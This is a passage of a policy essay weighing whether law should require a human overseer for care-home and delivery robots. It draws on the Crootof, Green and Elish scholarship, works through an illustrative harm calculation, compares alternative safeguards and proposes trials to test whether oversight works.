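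Comparing fleets with and without a person on board is harder still. Companies tend to remove the person first where their software works best, so driverless cars may have fewer crashes because of easier routes or better software. US regulators collect crash reports for both driverless systems and driver assistance, but the reports don't include matching mileage, and companies differ in how they learn about crashes. In June 2026, two senators criticised Tesla's safety claims for its driver-assistance system on similar grounds. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, Tesla compared different kinds of crash, compared new cars with the whole US fleet and used incomplete data.

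Even basic counts are unreliable for delivery robots. Starship says its robots have travelled 24 million kilometres and made 11 million deliveries. After the Tallinn crash, an Estonian road-safety official told ERR News that the national accident database contained no delivery-robot accidents with casualties, but that some incidents may have gone unreported. No passenger on the bus in Tallinn asked for an ambulance, the bus continued on its route, and the transport company received a complaint about a passenger's health only later.

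## Should the law require that a human can intervene?

The law has good reason to require that people near a robot can stop or refuse it, but much less reason to require a dedicated overseer to prevent accidents. A stop control within a resident's reach costs little and gives her some say over a machine in her home. An overseer costs far more, may prevent few injuries, and can be blamed for failures they had no real chance to prevent. Requiring an overseer makes sense where tests show that having one reduces harm for a particular robot and task.

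Lawmakers who require a human to be involved often don't say what that person is there to do. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) takes no position on whether machines should make decisions alone, but it lists nine jobs that a law might want a person to do. These include correcting errors, stopping a failing system, protecting people's dignity, slowing the process down, keeping someone employed and taking responsibility. Each job needs different powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change what the machine does, someone who explains its decisions must understand them but need not be able to change them, and someone who is there to take the blame needs no powers.

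The three law professors also warn of what they call the "MABA-MABA trap", named after lists dating from 1951 of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers fall into it when they assume that a team will combine the machine's speed with the person's flexibility. The team may instead be as slow as the person and as rigid as the machine.

### When something unexpected happens

The strongest practical argument for a requirement is that people can deal with situations the designers never considered. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a driver who steers around a kangaroo although she has never seen one. In the lounge, a resident might lean on the tea robot to get out of his chair. If the robot drives off, he falls. A care worker would see the danger at once, whereas the robot may detect only that someone is touching its tray.

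A case from Michigan suggests that human review can reduce an automated system's errors but still leave many. The state's unemployment agency used an automated system to accuse people of fraud. A later audit found that 93% of the accusations made without human review were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had also reviewed. The reviewed cases may have been easier, so the reviewers may not account for the whole difference. Even the lower error rate would probably be too high for a robot in a care home.

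Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, is much more pessimistic. He examined 41 laws, proposals, guidelines and manuals from around the world and compared what they expected of overseers with research on how people use algorithms. He concluded that people are bad at judging when to overrule an algorithm. London police officers, for instance, accepted three times as many matches from a live facial recognition system as were correct. American judges often overrode advice to release defendants, in ways that increased detention and racial disparities.

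Green does cite an exception, in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. They had information about each family besides the algorithm's score, and a care worker who knows the residents has a similar advantage over a robot.

Green's evidence also fits robots imperfectly. It comes mostly from predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, where the right answer is hard to know even years later. An overseer can much more easily see that a robot is about to pull away from a man who is leaning on it. Green argues that overseers face an almost impossible task because they must check systems that outperform them. Robots outperform people at braking but not yet at much of their handling work, so his objection is strongest for sudden collisions and weakest for slow, visible problems.

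An overseer with bad information can make an unexpected situation worse. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had jammed open and cooling water was draining away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. A local journalist later said that the plant would have saved itself if nobody had intervened. A remote operator could make the same kind of mistake if the display shows that a robot's gripper is closed when the mug it was holding has slipped out. If the law requires an overseer, it should therefore also require that they be shown the information they need.

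### Behaviour that tests cannot fully cover

Supporters of a requirement can also point out that nobody can yet verify everything a robot whose behavior is learned might do. A regulator would need about three million hours of operation without a serious injury to show, with 95% confidence, that a robot causes one less than once in a million hours. A hundred robots working ten hours a day would take more than eight years to reach that total, and a major software update might mean starting again. Until that evidence exists, it seems prudent to have someone who can stop the robot.

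But nobody has verified the human overseer either. In Green's view, an agency that doesn't trust an algorithm without frequent human corrections should improve the algorithm or stop using it. By the same reasoning, having a care worker in the room does not make a robot safe if it is too unpredictable to run near frail people.

This reply goes too far for supervised testing, where Waymo's test drivers seem to have prevented collisions. A law could reasonably require such attendants during a trial if it also required the developer to collect the evidence needed to decide whether they can be removed. Otherwise, a company could keep a nominal attendant for years and never find out how safe its robot is.

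Engineers can also verify some limits without understanding the learned model. If a separate controller caps the robot's speed at half a metre a second, testers can check that the cap holds whatever the model outputs. The cap won't stop the robot from handing someone the wrong pills, so a person may still have to check the pills.

### Control for the people affected

Crootof and colleagues describe a view, common in Europe, that leaving important decisions about people to machines treats those people as objects. This is a reason for human involvement even where it would not prevent accidents. With robots, it matters most for intimate care. A woman who does not want a robot to wash her should be able to refuse, even if the robot is gentler than the staff. Evidence that people are poor overseers does not weaken her claim, because her refusal is not meant to improve the robot's performance.

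But her claim supports giving her control. If a remote operator has the stop button, she is as powerless as before, and a stranger sees her undressed on camera. A law based on dignity should require that she be able to refuse from her bed or chair, and then get help from a person if she wants it.

The main objection to letting residents stop a robot is that they may stop things they need, such as a reminder to take medicine. But residents can already refuse a human carer, and care homes have to deal with that. The robot can stop and call a member of staff. When it is lifting someone, "stop" should mean lowering them safely.

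### Who takes the blame?

Elish warns that when a human is in charge, the wrong person may answer for an accident. The nearest operator may have had little control but still absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology. She calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses to protect the people inside.

Elish's main example from aviation is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the plane's airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots responded wrongly. American headlines focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors. Elish writes that under the certification rules, an autopilot still counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. A robot could pass a similar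 test by sending an alert and leaving a care worker to handle what happened next.

Green describes something similar in Detroit, where police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective had a chance to check the match, so he bears some blame, but the chief had decided to use the system.

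These are well-known cases chosen to illustrate a problem, so they don't show how common it is. Elish also discusses a case in which blame fell mainly on the manufacturer's software rather than the operators. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses. She suggests the software was blamed partly because investigators had months to find the cause before the story became public, and partly because the technicians could not see that anything was wrong. If Elish is right, giving a care worker a live view of the robot may expose the worker to more blame, even if the view comes too late to prevent harm.

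The fatal Uber crash in Tempe, which Elish discusses, only partly fits her warning. The operator pleaded guilty and Uber was not prosecuted, but federal investigators blamed both.

The law can reduce this problem while keeping human oversight. *Humans Outside the Loop* proposes moving liability from the people who work with an AI system to the people who make its design choices, and notes that contracts often shield AI companies from claims. The EU's new Product Liability Directive partly does this for products sold from 9 December 2026. If a defective robot injures someone, the manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes the victim by showing that a third party, such as an inattentive care worker, also contributed. But a court can reduce the compensation if the victim was at fault. An instruction that makes the resident responsible for watching the robot could therefore fail to prevent an accident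 and also reduce his compensation afterwards.

A care home can also make someone accountable without keeping a person beside the robot, by naming a manager who chose the robot, receives the incident reports and has the power to withdraw it.

### Does a requirement prevent more harm than it causes?

A simple calculation can test whether requiring a human overseer makes people safer. A hazard here is an event that would injure someone if nobody intervened.

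share of hazards averted = chance of noticing × chance of acting in time × chance of acting rightly

Suppose the overseer has a 0.5 chance of noticing a hazard, a 0.4 chance of acting in time once they notice it, and a 0.9 chance of doing the right thing if they act in time. Out of 100 hazards, the overseer would notice 50, act in time in 20 and do the right thing in 18. If each of those 18 interventions prevents one injury, the requirement helps only if interventions cause fewer than 18 equally serious injuries.

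Most of those injuries will happen on deliveries with no hazard. Suppose the 100 hazards arise over 100,000 deliveries, and the overseer needlessly stops the robot on 1% of the others, or about 1,000 times. If one needless stop in 100 injures someone, the overseer causes ten injuries and prevents 18. If needless stops double to 2%, the overseer causes about 20 injuries and does more harm than good. Stopping a wheeled robot that carries a mug with a lid should injure people far less often than this, but stopping a humanoid that falls over when someone cuts its power could injure them more often.

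The numbers are invented, but the calculation shows where improvement would help most.

| Change to the overseer's job | Hazards averted out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No change | 18 |
| Chance of noticing rises from 0.5 to 0.8 | 29 |
| Chance of acting in time rises from 0.4 to 0.8 | 36 |
| Overseer always acts rightly | 20 |

A slower robot or a wrist-worn stop button might double a worker's chance of acting in time. More training in what to do could avert at most two more hazards, though training is probably the easiest measure for a care home to document.

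An overseer's chance of acting in time also varies greatly between hazards. Even a perfectly attentive overseer can almost never act in time when a child runs in front of the robot, but a worker may have half a minute if the robot sets off towards the wrong resident with a hot drink. An average over both cases would be a poor basis for a law, because it would suggest that an overseer gives some protection in each.

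A requirement can also look better than it is when automatic safety functions already prevent many of the hazards. If they prevent 80 of the 100 hazards, only 20 remain for the overseer, who would avert fewer than four of them with the same chances. The overseer may avert more by noticing what the sensors miss, or fewer by relying on the same cameras.

A manufacturer may also make its robot less cautious because a person is overseeing it. Suppose this raises the number of hazards from 100 to 122, and the overseer averts 18% of them. About 100 injuries would remain, as many as the more cautious robot would have caused with nobody watching. Uber took a risk of this kind when it delayed its test car's emergency response.

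The calculation should also count the work the overseer would otherwise have done. If a resident falls while the care worker who would have caught him is in the next room watching the robot, his injury is one of the harms of the requirement.

### What else could the law require?

The main alternatives to an overseer catch different hazards.

| Safeguard | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
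| Automatic safety functions | Collisions with people the sensors detect | People the sensors miss; scalds; mistakes about who gets what |
| Limits on speed, force and task | Nothing as such, but they make many errors less harmful, including unforeseen ones | Harm that needs no speed or force, if the task is still allowed |
| Approval before irreversible actions | The wrong person, place or time | Anything that changes after the approval; errors the approver doesn't check for |
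| Requests for help | Problems the robot recognises | Problems it does not recognise |
| Performance standards | Common failures, before the robot is sold | Rare failures; homes unlike the test site |
| Monitoring by an institution | Patterns across many robots | The first injuries; anything nobody records |

Limits should come first in most homes and care settings because they work even if no person or machine detects the danger. A robot that carries only lukewarm drinks at half a metre a second is safer if its camera fails while the care worker is off sick. The limits also make the robot slower and less capable. Manufacturers will resist them more than a rule requiring overseers, since the care home pays for the overseer.

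Automatic functions have to handle sudden collisions, but they need an independent check because a faulty camera can both cause a mistake and hide it. A function that lets robots ask people for help is cheap to add, but the law should not rely on it for safety.

Approval is a better use of human judgement when an action is hard to undo and can wait. Crootof and colleagues would call this a "friction" role, because the person is there to slow the process down. For example, a nurse who must approve a dose before a robot hands it out has time to notice that it belongs to someone else. In the study by Shi and colleagues, people who judged plans without help did well enough to make this kind of check look promising. But a nurse who must also approve routine actions, such as serving tea, will soon approve everything without checking, so the law should require approval for only a short list of actions.

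Green offers a way to decide what belongs on that list. He would leave a decision mainly to people if it calls for individual judgement or if the algorithm is untrustworthy. A machine can mostly decide alone if it is trustworthy and the decision follows clear rules. Braking for an obstacle follows a clear rule, so the robot can do it alone once tests show that it brakes reliably. Whether to wake a resident for breakfast depends on how she slept and what she would want, so staff should decide that however good the robot becomes.

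Performance standards can cover the person and the machine together, and American law already sets such standards in a few dangerous industries. Crootof and colleagues describe the federal rules for systems that stop trains automatically. Designers must allow for a driver's limited memory and attention, and the system must warn her early enough to act and tell her what it has done and why. Companies must keep logs of hazards and record their assumptions about human performance so that they can later check them against experience. A robot maker that assumes an attendant will stop its machine within two seconds might have to record that figure and check it. Rules like these are expensive and need expert regulators, so they would suit a lifting robot better than a robot vacuum cleaner.

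Monitoring after deployment can find failures that no single overseer would recognise as a pattern. Suppose a robot spills a scalding drink once in 10,000 deliveries. A care home with ten deliveries a day would see this about once every three years and might blame bad luck. Across 500 such homes, it would happen every two days on average. A regulator that received all the reports could order a fix within weeks, but only if homes had to report and the regulator knew how many deliveries they had made.

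Green's main safeguard applies before an agency starts using an algorithm. The agency would have to publish its reasons for using it, with evidence that any human oversight works, and obtain public approval. A private care home does not answer to voters as a government agency does, so for robots, a care inspectorate could review the evidence once for each model. The home could then show that evidence to residents and families before buying.

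### How could anyone test whether oversight works?

A law that requires effective oversight needs a way to check whether a company has provided it. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe methods ranging from simple checklists to experiments. Their short paper reports no experiment of its own.

An auditor with a checklist might confirm that the overseer has received training, has heard about automation bias (the tendency to trust machines too much), and has a stop button. This check is easy and will catch a company that has done nothing. But the tea robot would pass even if its stop button were on its back, where nobody could reach it while the robot was moving. A worker who has learned about automation bias could also still ignore the robot. In another paper from 2025, Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier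 object that the EU's AI Act calls for awareness of this bias without adequately addressing the design and working conditions that help to cause it.

A better checklist would cover the overseer's situation. Sarah Sterz and colleagues defended human oversight in 2024 on the condition that the overseer has real power over the system, access to the relevant facts, enough self-control to do the job and the right intentions. A night worker with 30 residents and no view of the corridor would lack access to the facts, however good her training. An auditor could establish that from the rota and a floor plan.

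In an experiment, overseers would watch the system for a set time while researchers recorded whether they detected errors, intervened when necessary and overrode the decisions they should have. Langer and colleagues think this gives much better evidence than a checklist, but it needs time, money and people who know how to run such studies. Results from one setting may not hold in another. It is also unclear how often to repeat the test after a software update or a change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and adding an experiment where the checklist leaves doubt.

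For robots that can seriously hurt someone, that seems too lenient. A checklist can give a clear result and still be wrong about whether anyone would stop the robot. The manufacturer could instead run the main experiment once for each model and type of setting, and each care home could hold short drills, like fire drills. This would spare small homes most of the cost, a concern Langer and colleagues share. They also warn that without concrete standards, a company can defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best available. Setting a pass mark before the test would prevent that.

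Regulators have some experience with such tests. The US Food and Drug Administration requires makers of certain medical devices to show that the intended users can operate them effectively, and its guidance suggests testing at least 15 people from each group of users. A test of that size can reveal an obvious design problem, such as a stop button that users can't find, but it is too small to measure reliability. Even if all 15 people succeed, the true failure rate could still be about 18%.

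### A trial with one tea robot

To measure oversight of the tea robot, researchers could plant failures among its normal deliveries. In ordinary service, they could use harmless mistakes like those suggested earlier for keeping staff alert. To test the case of the running child, they would need a mock lounge, a padded dummy on a track and actors to play the residents. A safety attendant would have a separate stop control, and researchers would count each time the attendant had to use it as a failure by the overseer.

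The researchers would record these results separately for each kind of failure:

| What to measure | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Noticing | The share of planted failures to which the overseer visibly reacts, or which they can describe when asked straight afterwards |
| Acting in time | Of those, the share in which the robot receives the command before the point of harm |
| Acting rightly | Of those, the share in which the action prevents the harm without creating another |
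| Needless interventions | Stops during normal deliveries, with a replay of the sensor log to show what the robot would have done |
| Harm from interventions | Spills, falls and blocked residents after a stop |
| Lost care | Minutes that staff spend watching or rescuing the robot |

The first three rows give the numbers for the harm calculation. The next two give the harm to subtract from it, and the last shows how much staff time oversight takes away from residents.

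The hardest choice is how often to plant a failure. If every fifth delivery goes wrong, staff will watch the robot closely and seem much better at catching failures than they would be in normal use. With one failure in 50 deliveries, a home that serves ten drinks a day would need 500 days to produce 100 failures. Ten homes could do it in 50 days. Even one failure in 50 is far more frequent than real danger should be, so the results would probably still overstate how well staff oversee the robot.

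A trial of this size would give only a rough estimate. If staff averted 18 of 100 failures, the true rate could plausibly be between about 12% and 27%, and the range would be wider if a few workers accounted for most of the successes. That would be precise enough to distinguish a useful overseer from a nominal one, but not to rank two similar designs.

The trial should also repeat the same failures at half speed with nobody assigned to watch, and again with a worker approving each errand before the robot sets off. If the slower robot hits the dummy less often than the supervised one, the law should require the lower speed. If the worker catches most of the drinks going to the wrong armchair when approving errands, the worker can check each order in the kitchen and then go back to the residents.
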